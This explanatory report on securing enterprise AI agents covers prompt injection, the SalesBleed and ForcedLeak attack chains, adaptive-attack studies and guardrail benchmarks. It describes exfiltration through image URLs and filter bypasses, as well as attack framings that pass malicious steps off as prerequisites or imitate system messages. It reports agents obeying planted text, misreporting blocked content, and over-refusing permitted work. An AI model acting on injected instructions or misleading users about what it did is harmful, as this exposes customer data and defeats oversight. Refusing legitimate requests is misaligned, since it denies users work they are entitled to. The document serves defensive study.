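# Security engineering for enterprise AI agents: guardrails, access control, audit logging and defence against prompt injection

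## What is an enterprise AI agent, and how does prompt injection work?

An enterprise AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so that the text it produces triggers actions in a company's systems. An agent can look up an invoice, correct it and email the customer, whereas a chatbot can only answer questions about it. Companies build agents for sales, customer support, procurement and IT maintenance by connecting a model to the databases and messaging systems they already run.

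That connection creates a security problem. Agents read a lot of text by people outside the company (emails, web pages, entries in online forms), and a language model can follow instructions in any of it. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing instructions in text that the agent will read. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The harm depends on what the agent can reach and do, so defenders work on its permissions, outgoing connections and records as well as on the model.

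### A sales assistant, step by step

Take an invented company with an AI sales assistant. Dana, a sales representative for the region North, uses it every day. The assistant has three tools:

| Tool | Ordinary use | What an attacker could want from it |
|---|---|---|
| `query_records` | Finds customer and sales records | Other customers' details, deal sizes |
| `send_email` | Writes to customers from the company's address | A way to carry data out, or to send fraudulent mail |
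| `update_record` | Changes fields in a record | False entries, such as an altered contact address |

The assistant also reads leads, the records of possible new customers. Anyone on the internet can create a lead by filling in a form on the company's website.

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to summarise this week's leads and suggest whom she should call first. Five things happen.

1. The software around the model puts together a text. It starts with the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions about what the assistant is for and how it should behave. Descriptions of the three tools come next, and then Dana's request.
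2. The model processes this text and produces a continuation. Here that is a tool call, a structured request with a name and arguments, along the lines of `query_records(table="leads", region="North", since="Monday")`.
3. The model cannot run anything itself. Ordinary software parses the tool call, attaches the credentials and sends the query to the database.
4. The database returns, say, twelve leads. The software pastes them onto the end of the text, including whatever each person typed into the comments box.
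5. The model runs again, on the whole of the longer text. It may produce another tool call, perhaps to check whether one of these companies is already a customer, or it may write Dana's summary. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool or when the software reaches a limit on the number of steps.

From the fourth step on, the model's decisions depend on a text that strangers partly wrote.

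### One stream of text

The system prompt, the user's message and the results of tools all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Developers put markers between these parts and train models to give the system prompt more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and the extra weight is a learned tendency rather than a check that either passes or fails, like a permission check in an operating system.

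The programmer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022. He took the name from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a careless program runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from, because everything ends up "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that, because of this lack of separation, there may never be an equally complete fix for prompt injection.

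Now suppose that the comments box of one of Dana's twelve leads contains a few sentences asking the assistant to look up other customers and pass on their details, instead of a question about prices. The model may well ignore this request. But its output varies from run to run, and as Willison points out, an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways.

This is indirect prompt injection. The attacker never talks to the agent, and Dana, who triggers the attack, only asked for a summary. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing, such as a customer who tries to persuade a support agent to give a refund, or Dana if she tried to get the assistant to show her the records for South. The company knows who Dana is and can hold her to account, but it knows almost nothing about the person who filled in the form.

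People often confuse both kinds of prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its developer's own rules and produce, in Willison's example, a recipe for napalm. Willison thinks this confusion does practical damage, because developers who mistake prompt injection for jailbreaking will see it as an embarrassment for the model's vendor and conclude that it is someone else's problem. The attacks also differ technically. Someone jailbreaking a model wants it to do something it has been trained to refuse, whereas someone injecting instructions may only need routine actions, such as the account lookups and emails that the sales assistant handles all day. An attacker can also combine the two, using jailbreaking tricks to make an injected instruction more persuasive.

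### The confused deputy

In computer security, the assistant is called a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The stranger who filled in the web form has no account at Dana's company and cannot query its database, but the assistant can. When the assistant's tool call arrives, the database checks whether the caller may read customer accounts, finds that it may, and returns the rows. The check works as designed, but it has no information about who originated the request.

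*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, treats this pattern as a main danger of agents. The agencies come from the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. NCSC-NZ's notice, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), dates the guidance to 1 May 2026. In one scenario from the guidance, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then use it to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate, because every action ran under the identity of a trusted agent.

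Another of the agencies' scenarios requires no break-in. An agent that installs security patches has write access across the file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both tasks.

Least privilege, the rule that an agent should hold only the permissions its task requires, would have stopped the patching agent from deleting logs. It helps less with Dana's assistant. If the assistant needs the customer accounts in North to do its job, an attacker can reach them through an injected instruction.

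### SalesBleed

A real case closely resembles this example. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software and Agentforce, a platform for building agents on top of it. On 24 September 2026, security researchers at Zenity Labs published a set of weaknesses in Agentforce under the name SalesBleed. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, quotes their report and describes the attack chain.

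The attack began with Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that turns entries in a public form into CRM records. The attacker submitted a lead containing hidden instructions, without needing a password or access to the target's Salesforce environment. The instructions took effect only when an employee asked Agentforce to process the new lead. Antipov (2026) adds in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a Russian account of the findings, that the record stayed in the table afterwards, so each later request about the same lead could trigger the instructions again.

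The agent followed the instructions and queried the database. In the researchers' set-up, the part of Agentforce that handled leads could also read customer accounts. The researchers extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses, but according to the Zenity report, as quoted by Poireault, the injection "could have asked for anything the subagent's Query Records tool can reach".

The agent then put the data in the web address of an image on the attacker's server and included the image in its reply. Browsers load images automatically, so displaying the reply sent that server a request containing the data. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything.

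Salesforce's Trusted URLs feature is supposed to prevent this by blocking links and images that point to domains the company has not approved, but it mishandled certain unusual addresses and let them through. According to Antipov, the agent could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content when the request had already gone out.

The researchers found a second way to get data out through Slack, the workplace messaging service, which fetches the pages behind links to show previews. They also found that Agentforce could reply in Slack threads without asking the user to confirm and without showing clearly who had started the message. An outsider could therefore have used the company's own agent to post phishing messages to its staff. In an August 2025 entry in its *Security Advisories*, Salesforce cited prompt injection as the reason for requiring confirmation before agent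 actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, but the Slack reply evidently still ran without confirmation.

According to Antipov's timeline, Zenity reported the weaknesses on 1 June, confirmed the fix for the Trusted URLs bypass on 19 August, checked the labelling of Slack messages on 20 August, and confirmed the repair of the whole chain, including the confirmation step in Slack, by 21 September. Poireault says Salesforce fully fixed the problem on 18 August, five weeks before publication, but that date fits only the Trusted URLs bypass.

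The accounts also disagree about whose permissions the agent used, which matters beyond this case. Antipov writes that the agent could reach the records open to the user who made the request. In a Japanese report, *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, 三村 (2026) writes that the agent used its own legitimate permissions. If Antipov is right, an attack through a junior employee's request exposes what that employee can see, but if the agent had its own permissions, the attack could expose much more, whoever made the request.

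三村 found no sign in the public material that anyone had used SalesBleed against a real company. A security firm's demonstration of the attack is good evidence that it worked on a commercial product, but doesn't show how often criminals try it.

SalesBleed is hard to dismiss as a one-off because a year earlier another firm, Noma Security, had found a flaw in Agentforce called ForcedLeak, with a severity score of 9.4. Willison (2025) writes in *ForcedLeak* that the malicious instructions came in through the same Web-to-Lead form and the data left through an image. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce responded by enforcing Trusted URLs and securing an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. The filter that failed in SalesBleed was therefore Salesforce's fix for ForcedLeak.

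Microsoft's agents have been vulnerable too. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (OECD, 2026), an incident database entry, covers Capsule Security's finding that attackers could extract company data through public forms in both Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both vendors issued patches. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three zero-click attack chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot that start from emails, a year after a similar flaw called EchoLeak. Cato AI Labs, the research team of a security vendor, found these chains, although the trade press made them sound like criminal attacks. For example, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) uses the word "campaign" in its headline.

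### Three ingredients

Zenity's researchers argued that the same path to a leak as in SalesBleed exists in any agent that processes records from untrusted outsiders, has tools that reach sensitive data, and displays links or images to its users, which gives the data a way out.

Willison had described the same combination in June 2025 and called it the "lethal trifecta". His third ingredient is a little broader than Zenity's because it includes any means of communicating with the outside, such as a web request by a tool or a link that a user might click. He had also collected dozens of such attacks going back to 2023, and found that vendors almost always fixed them promptly, usually by blocking the particular route the attacker had used to send data out. These fixes left the model as likely as before to follow planted text. The step from ForcedLeak to SalesBleed fits this pattern well.

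His advice to people who connect tools themselves is to avoid combining all three ingredients, because the theft fails if any one is missing. But Dana's assistant needs two of them to do its job, which is to read leads and look up customers. That leaves the company to restrict the third, the ways data can get out, and the agent's list of tools doesn't show all of them. The company could limit `send_email` to known addresses, but in SalesBleed the data left through the chat window when it displayed an image. A company that limited only its agent's tools would have missed this, because nobody would think to list the chat window as a tool.

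The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent can also do damage without leaking anything. If an injected instruction makes the assistant use `update_record` to change a customer's contact address, no data has left the company, but Dana may send the next contract to a stranger. The phishing messages in Slack similarly needed outside content and an agent with permission to post.

### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

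The joint guidance covers a much wider field than prompt injection. ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires, or when an attacker steals or imitates its identity. One of their examples is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way an organisation sets the system up. It may connect outside components without reviewing their access, or check permissions once at start-up and rely on that answer from then on.
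- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in ways nobody intended, such as one that disables security updates to keep a server running without interruption. The agencies also place prompt injection and jailbreaks here.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data, through which one faulty output can spread.
- Accountability risks concern the difficulty of finding out afterwards what an agent did and why, from logs that may be fragmented, repetitive and enormous.

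SalesBleed falls under at least four of these categories, so a company that had addressed only one would still have had a problem. The model followed planted text (behaviour), the agent handling leads could also read accounts (privilege), the address filter had a flaw (design), and messages appeared in Slack with no clear sender (accountability).

The guidance organises its controls by stage of a system's life. At the design stage, the agencies want each agent to be a distinct principal, meaning an identity that can hold permissions and be held accountable for its actions, with its own cryptographic keys. They also want overlapping defences and points at which a human can intervene. Developers should then filter inputs for malicious instructions, restrict the agent to an approved list of tools, build in logging, and attack the system themselves to find its weaknesses (red teaming). The recommendations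 for deployment include isolating risky agents, gradually expanding what the agent may do, and adding guardrails, which are checks that run beside the model and can block or escalate an action. In operation, a central service should authorise every request as it arrives, staff should monitor the agent continuously, and a person should approve any action with serious consequences. The agencies insist that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when approval is necessary.

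The guidance does not separate measures an administrator can switch on in a settings screen from those that take months of engineering. It also gives no figures for how well any measure works, though the agencies concede that input controls only "partially mitigate" common risks. They add that existing catalogues of threats, including OWASP's list for language models, may miss attacks specific to agents.

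Their most restrictive advice, given at the start, is that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access and should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They suggest asking first whether a repetitive process needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the process may be safer. In the conclusion, they more mildly advise deploying agents in stages, beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks, and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The two recommendations are not quite the same, because staged deployment implies that an agent may move on to riskier work. Much of the guidance assumes that agents will do such work, and it includes rules for approving high-stakes actions.

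A strict reading of the opening advice rules out Dana's assistant, because customer records are sensitive data. A version that complied might only summarise new leads for her, with no access to existing accounts and no means of sending email. Some companies would find that worth having. Companies that connect agents to their full CRM go beyond what the six agencies consider prudent, and they depend on the rest of the list to limit the added risk.

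## Can the model be trusted to refuse injected instructions?

If a model reliably ignored instructions in text written by outsiders, Dana's sales assistant would need few other protections against strangers. Developers try to achieve this by changing the text the model receives or by training the model further. Both methods make injected instructions less likely to work, and the best models of late 2026 resist them far better than the models of a year earlier, but attackers who try enough times still get through. The same models also apply a company's permission rules unreliably when those rules exist only as text.

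### Rules, markers and reminders in the prompt

The easiest defence to add is a written rule. The system prompt of Dana's assistant could state that the comments in a lead are information about a customer and never instructions. But the person who fills in the form can also write instructions in the comments. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, trace this approach to the time of GPT-3.5, when developers added short instructions to switch a feature off and attackers soon learned to switch it back on with instructions of their own.

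Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft researchers, marks the border between trusted and outside text with special delimiters, which the system prompt explains. The twelve leads would reach the model inside these delimiters. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the model processes Dana's question last. Both techniques make the intended task more prominent, but the model still processes everything the attacker wrote.

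### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks anything a tool returns. They collect examples in which lower-ranked text contradicts higher-ranked text, and reward the model for following the higher-ranked text.

Two research methods apply the same idea specifically to prompt injection. StruQ, short for "structured queries", puts the request and the data into separately marked fields, then trains the model on examples with instructions planted in the data field, where the correct answer ignores them. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to the same poisoned input, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the planted text, to make the first kind more likely. Meta SecAlign extends the method to agents.

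Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely each continuation is, so the effect of training doesn't depend on a reminder in the prompt. But training only strengthens a learned tendency and doesn't add a check on where an instruction came from.

### Why SQL injection is a misleading comparison

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre bases its warning that prompt injection may never have a complete fix on this point. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, makes the argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which says that many security professionals with a background in web applications assume prompt injection is like SQL injection, and that this assumption is dangerous.

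A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. Parameterised queries, the standard fix for SQL injection, work because the engine enforces that difference. Some ARM processors similarly tag each part of memory with its purpose and enforce the tags. In David C's view, marking data, training models to prioritise instructions over data and trying to detect attacks all add the distinction on top of a technology that lacks it.

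David C therefore proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but here they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage. He writes that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For Dana's company, that would be a stranger using `query_records`, `send_email` and `update_record`. He likes a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the assistant would lose access to customer accounts whenever it read leads. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

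He still recommends the softer measures, and even wrapping outside content in XML tags can help. But he tells buyers to be wary of any product whose vendor claims to "stop" prompt injection, and he warns against relying on a list of blocked phrases.

There is therefore no guarantee that a model will refuse injected instructions. Its learned tendency to refuse them could still, in principle, make successful attacks rare enough for most purposes, and until the autumn of 2025 published experiments seemed to show that it did.

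### The attacker moves second

Most of those experiments used static attacks, in which researchers took a fixed list of texts that had worked on earlier systems and counted how many still worked. Nasr and colleagues, 14 researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, objected that a real attacker sees the defence and then adapts to it. They attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to each one.

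In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores how close each came to the attacker's goal, and uses the scores to write better candidates. One version trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and another uses a language model to rewrite the most promising candidates. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

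The 12 defences used prompting, training, separate filters, or checks that rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated tasks for agents with tools. Static attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, and the adaptive search succeeded in more than 95%. People in the competition produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

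Training the model to ignore injected instructions did no better. The Meta SecAlign paper had reported that static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Against StruQ, an attack trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case the researchers tried.

Many of the successful attack texts presented the malicious step as something the model had to do before it could carry out the user's task, rather than telling it to abandon that task, which is why repeating the user's request helped so little. Attacks on the trained models often imitated system-level messages, exploiting the rule that such messages take priority.

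Nasr and colleagues set no limit on the attackers' computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They also warn that the rates for different defences are not comparable, since they mostly kept each original paper's test. So the results don't mean that 95% of attacks on a company using spotlighting would succeed. But they show that a figure from a static test is a poor guide to how a defence will perform against a skilled attacker. A buyer who sees "blocks 99% of attacks" in a brochure should ask who wrote the attacks, and when.

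### Swarms of attacking agents

Models have improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) tested whether the newest models can resist adaptive attackers.

The team generated 100 scenarios using 249 invented tools. In one scenario, a model books a tutoring session for a user and also has tools for recording health data. The attacker controls part of the result returned by the last booking step. The attack succeeds if the model's next action is to log a particular set of vital signs with the right values.

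Sixteen AI agents in eight teams search for a text that achieves this. They test candidates on the target model, see the scores, consult leaderboards and leave notes for teammates. Each agent may make 20 queries per scenario, so the swarm can make up to 320. The researchers switched off Google's external defences, so the results for its models describe the models alone. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted a swarm of Gemini 4 Argon agents.

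| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted at 150 queries | Scenarios resisted at the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, which a company can download and run itself. Kurakin and colleagues note that these models do well on ordinary capability benchmarks, so a company can't infer resistance to injection from general ability. A company that chose one of them for the sales assistant to keep data in-house would rely almost entirely on controls outside the model.

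The attacker's strength mattered as much as the defender's. When weaker Gemini Flash models ran the swarm, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios at 150 queries. It failed in 13 of them when the attacker was another copy of Argon, which was better at making the attacker's tool call look like a necessary step in the legitimate task. The same trick had worked against sandwiching a year earlier. A perfect score may therefore not hold once a better attacking model comes out.

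### Why the attackers' goals were harmless

The attacker's goal, logging someone's vital signs, was deliberately harmless. A model can resist an injected instruction because it came from the wrong source or because the action looks harmful. Most earlier benchmarks used openly malicious goals, so they could not separate these two reasons. When the goal is harmless, a model has little reason to refuse except that the user never asked for the action.

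Kurakin and colleagues add that individually harmless steps can combine into an attack. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine for an administrator, but together they amount to ransomware. In Dana's case, a single routine step, such as changing a customer's contact address, would be enough for an attack.

The experiment doesn't show how often the same models would follow a plainly harmful instruction, such as sending a customer list to an unknown address. A model that logs the vital signs might well refuse to do that, so the 34% of scenarios in which attacks on Argon succeeded is not an estimate of successful data thefts. The experiment also doesn't show how a full product would have performed. In a smaller test, the team attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service, with the external defences on and AgentDojo's malicious goals. The swarm's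 method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries, compared with 97 of 100 within 150 queries for the same target model in the main experiment. However, the defences, goals, attacking model and number of tries all differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the defences.

A score after each of 320 queries is a lot of feedback, and someone filling in a web form usually sees no result. But an attacker could test attacks on their own account with the same platform, then submit only the text that worked.

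### The case that models are close to solving it

Gray Swan, a security company, runs an arena where people compete to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that every model failed at least some of the time. The accompanying paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI institutes. By the autumn, attacks carried over from the arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to Kurakin and colleagues. These attacks are closer to a static test because nobody rewrote them for the new models, but skilled people wrote them and they had beaten good models months earlier.

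Anthropic's system cards, which report its tests of each new model, support the same conclusion. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a model from late 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the figure for a hundred attempts would have been about 99%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

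Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a general Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in any of 129 browser-agent scenarios. The article, citing Anthropic, calls the model nearly immune when it runs in the company's own software. Zero out of 129 is an excellent result, but it is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and that bound applies only to attacks of the same quality.

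Results also depend on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

Progress hasn't been entirely steady either. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports the lowest attack success yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* nevertheless finds that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticises the card for disclosing this quietly under a reassuring headline. Fable is the same model as Mythos with stronger safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next version's system card,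 describes a model that resists indirect injection better but is relatively prone to accepting claims of authorization it can't verify, which injected text can easily contain.

The good results and the DeepMind results are compatible. A 2% rate after 15 attempts at a harmful goal doesn't predict the rate after 320 adaptive attempts at a harmless one, and Kurakin and colleagues tested neither Claude nor OpenAI's models. On this evidence, one of the best current models will probably ignore most injected text that someone copied from the internet and pasted into many web forms. It offers much less assurance against a patient attacker targeting one company. Google doesn't treat the problem as closed for its own office software. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that it isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

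### Permission rules written as text

Companies are also tempted to put access rules in the prompt, because writing that Dana may see only records for North takes a minute, while changing database permissions may take a week. The model then has to apply the rule to every request, including when Dana asks for South's records by mistake.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would refuse database questions that required data the user's role could not see. The prompt stated which tables and columns the role could see, and the model had to write a query or refuse. On one of two datasets, GPT-4o-mini refused 71% of the questions it should have, and Llama 3.1 refused 58%. When a second model call checked the finished query against the policy, these figures rose to 86% and 88%. Longer and more complex policies made every set-up less reliable. These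 were small models even in 2025, so the exact numbers are out of date.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten larger models on a harder task. Each of its 135 tests is a pair of nearly identical situations, and the model passes only if it acts in one and holds back in the other, so a model that always obeys or always refuses fails. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. A header added by the surrounding software shows that the memo came from a verified manager in one situation and from an unverified outsider in the other.

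Without any information about authority, the models passed 5.8% of pairs, which is random variation because the two halves of each pair were indistinguishable. With source labels and a list of permissions in the prompt, they passed 49%. Nearly all of this gain came from refusing more of the forbidden requests, 86% instead of 40%. The models completed only about 60% of the permitted requests either way. In a sample of these failures, 22% were refusals because the material was sensitive, such as HR data, even though the user was entitled to it.

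The labels helped most in the tests that resemble prompt injection. When the models could see who had written a document, they refused about 91% of the requests from unverified outsiders. However, the documents were ordinary memos that nobody had revised after seeing a model refuse, so adaptive attackers would presumably succeed more often. Models also acted on a false label or permission written into the document itself in 25 of 300 runs. DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.7 did this most often.

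Siu and colleagues then calculated the pass rate if software outside the model blocked every forbidden action. It rose only to 63%, because blocking forbidden actions doesn't make a model do permitted work that it has declined. An external check would stop the leaks from Dana's assistant, but the assistant would still sometimes refuse to look up her own customers.

The most recent models have the same difficulty. *DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on 100 paired business tasks, such as paying an invoice to a new recipient. The agent had to find out for itself which policy applied and whether its conditions held. GPT-6.2 Astra handled both versions of a task correctly 59.8% of the time, Gemini 4 Neon 59.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 27.3%. Zhao and Lin kept tasks partly because models found them hard, so these scores understate how agents would do on everyday work.

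Astra and Neon failed in opposite ways. Astra refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests. Neon never carried out a forbidden action, but in about a third of the forbidden cases it opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to. Such premature reads made up 78.3% of violations across all the models. They are a risk even when the agent goes on to refuse the request, because if it also reads text from outsiders, the confidential data is in the same context as any injected instruction.

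Zhao and Lin tested a written checklist on 12 separate tasks with protected records. It named the applicable policy and the conditions to confirm, but not whether those conditions were met. With the checklist, success rates for the four models tested rose from 31–86% to 97–100%. Dana's company should write one too. But the experiment didn't test the checklist against planted text meant to talk the model out of the checks, and anyone can submit such text through the web form. If the database itself blocks access to records for South, it will do so whatever the model has read.

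## What do guardrails check, and how much do they stop?

Since no model refuses every injected instruction, companies add guardrails to their agents, which can block a text or an action, change it, or pass it to a person. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attackers beat most published filters. Most of the detection rates in this section come from fixed lists of attacks, so they are best-case figures.

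### Four places for a check

Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four points where a guardrail can intervene: the user's input, the tool call an agent proposes, the response a tool returns, and the final output. Microsoft still labels the two tool points as previews. Dana's request for a summary of this week's leads passes all four, in this order:

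1. **User input.** The software checks Dana's message before the model receives it. Direct injection would show up here, but Dana's request is innocent, so even a perfect check finds nothing.
2. **Retrieved content.** The database returns twelve leads, and a check runs on each before its text reaches the model. One of them contains the planted comment. The check can drop that lead, cut out the comment or attach a warning.
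3. **Proposed tool call.** Suppose the comment gets through, and the model asks to run `send_email` with a list of customers and an unknown address. The check now has a concrete action with named arguments to examine.
4. **Output.** The assistant writes its summary. A check can remove any image that loads from an outside server, which is how the data left in SalesBleed.

A check on a tool call often depends on earlier events, such as whether the assistant has just read text from a stranger. Microsoft's June 2026 specification for such checks requires the surrounding software to supply this history each time, because the check itself stores nothing between calls.

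### Rules, classifiers and second models

The simplest guardrail is a fixed rule that compares text or tool arguments with something a developer wrote in advance. Rules are fast and always give the same answer for the same input, but rules about wording miss whatever the developer didn't think of. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the text patterns from his own open-source tool on 8,276 attacks from three academic benchmarks. The patterns caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told a model to override its instructions, but only 35–45% of subtler attacks without explicit override keywords. Rules work better on tool calls. For example, a rule can check whether an email address appears in the customer table, and an attacker can't change the result by rewording the attack.

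A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples to score each text between 0 and 1. The company picks a threshold, and the software flags any text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent text.

The third option is to ask a second language model a question, such as whether a lead tries to make the assistant do something Dana didn't request. This handles new phrasing better, but it is slower and more expensive, and the attacker's text may work on the second model too. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a language model caught from 11% to 93% of indirect injections depending on which of four prompts it received, and its false alarm rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%.

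### LlamaFirewall, NeMo Guardrails and the cloud services

LlamaFirewall, an open-source toolkit from Meta, combines all three methods (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *LlamaFirewall*, 2025). Its main parts are Prompt Guard 2, a classifier for jailbreaks and injections; AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to audit the agent's reasoning for signs that something has redirected it; and CodeShield, which scans code that the agent writes. Dana's assistant doesn't write code, so it doesn't need CodeShield. Developers can add custom checks by writing a text pattern or a prompt.

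Meta tested its LlamaFirewall toolkit on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. According to thedailypac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025), attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without guardrails, 7.5% with Prompt Guard 2, 2.9% with AlignmentCheck and 1.75% with both. With both, the agent completed 42.7% of its legitimate tasks, a modest drop from its rate without guardrails.

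Meta's model card for the classifier, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, reports that the classifier detected 97.5% of direct jailbreaks in English at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A smaller version detected 88.7%. Checking 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, takes 92.4 milliseconds with the larger version and 19.3 milliseconds with the smaller one, both too short for Dana to notice.

However, the classifier only flags text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped a broader label, for any text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, because it was too vague to be useful. The classifier can therefore miss comments that present the attacker's request as an ordinary step in handling an enquiry, an approach that worked well in the experiments of both Nasr and Kurakin.

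*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 classifiers on the kind of text agents receive from their tools. It set each classifier's threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate on each of three benchmarks: AgentDojo, the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. The table shows the share of injections that each of four classifiers caught.

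| Classifier | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard did very well on BIPIA because its developers had trained it on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Liu concludes that a classifier works on text whose form resembles its training data. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack sentences in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts, and it detected those 53 no better than the other nine.

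Liu also counted how often a false alarm would have stopped a harmless task. At its default threshold, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 2.1% for Prompt Guard 2 and none for Horizon-Labs. PIGuard gave its highest score to a tool's message that a password had been updated.

Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails is a framework that gives developers a special-purpose language for defining which topics an assistant may discuss and how a dialogue should run. How much it stops depends on those rules, so it has no single detection rate. *AgentWall* (2026), which presents a tool for intercepting tool calls, describes NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall as mainly filters for a model's input and output, and its own tool as a complement to them. A company that installs NeMo Guardrails or LlamaFirewall still has to check what a tool call such as `update_record` is about to change.

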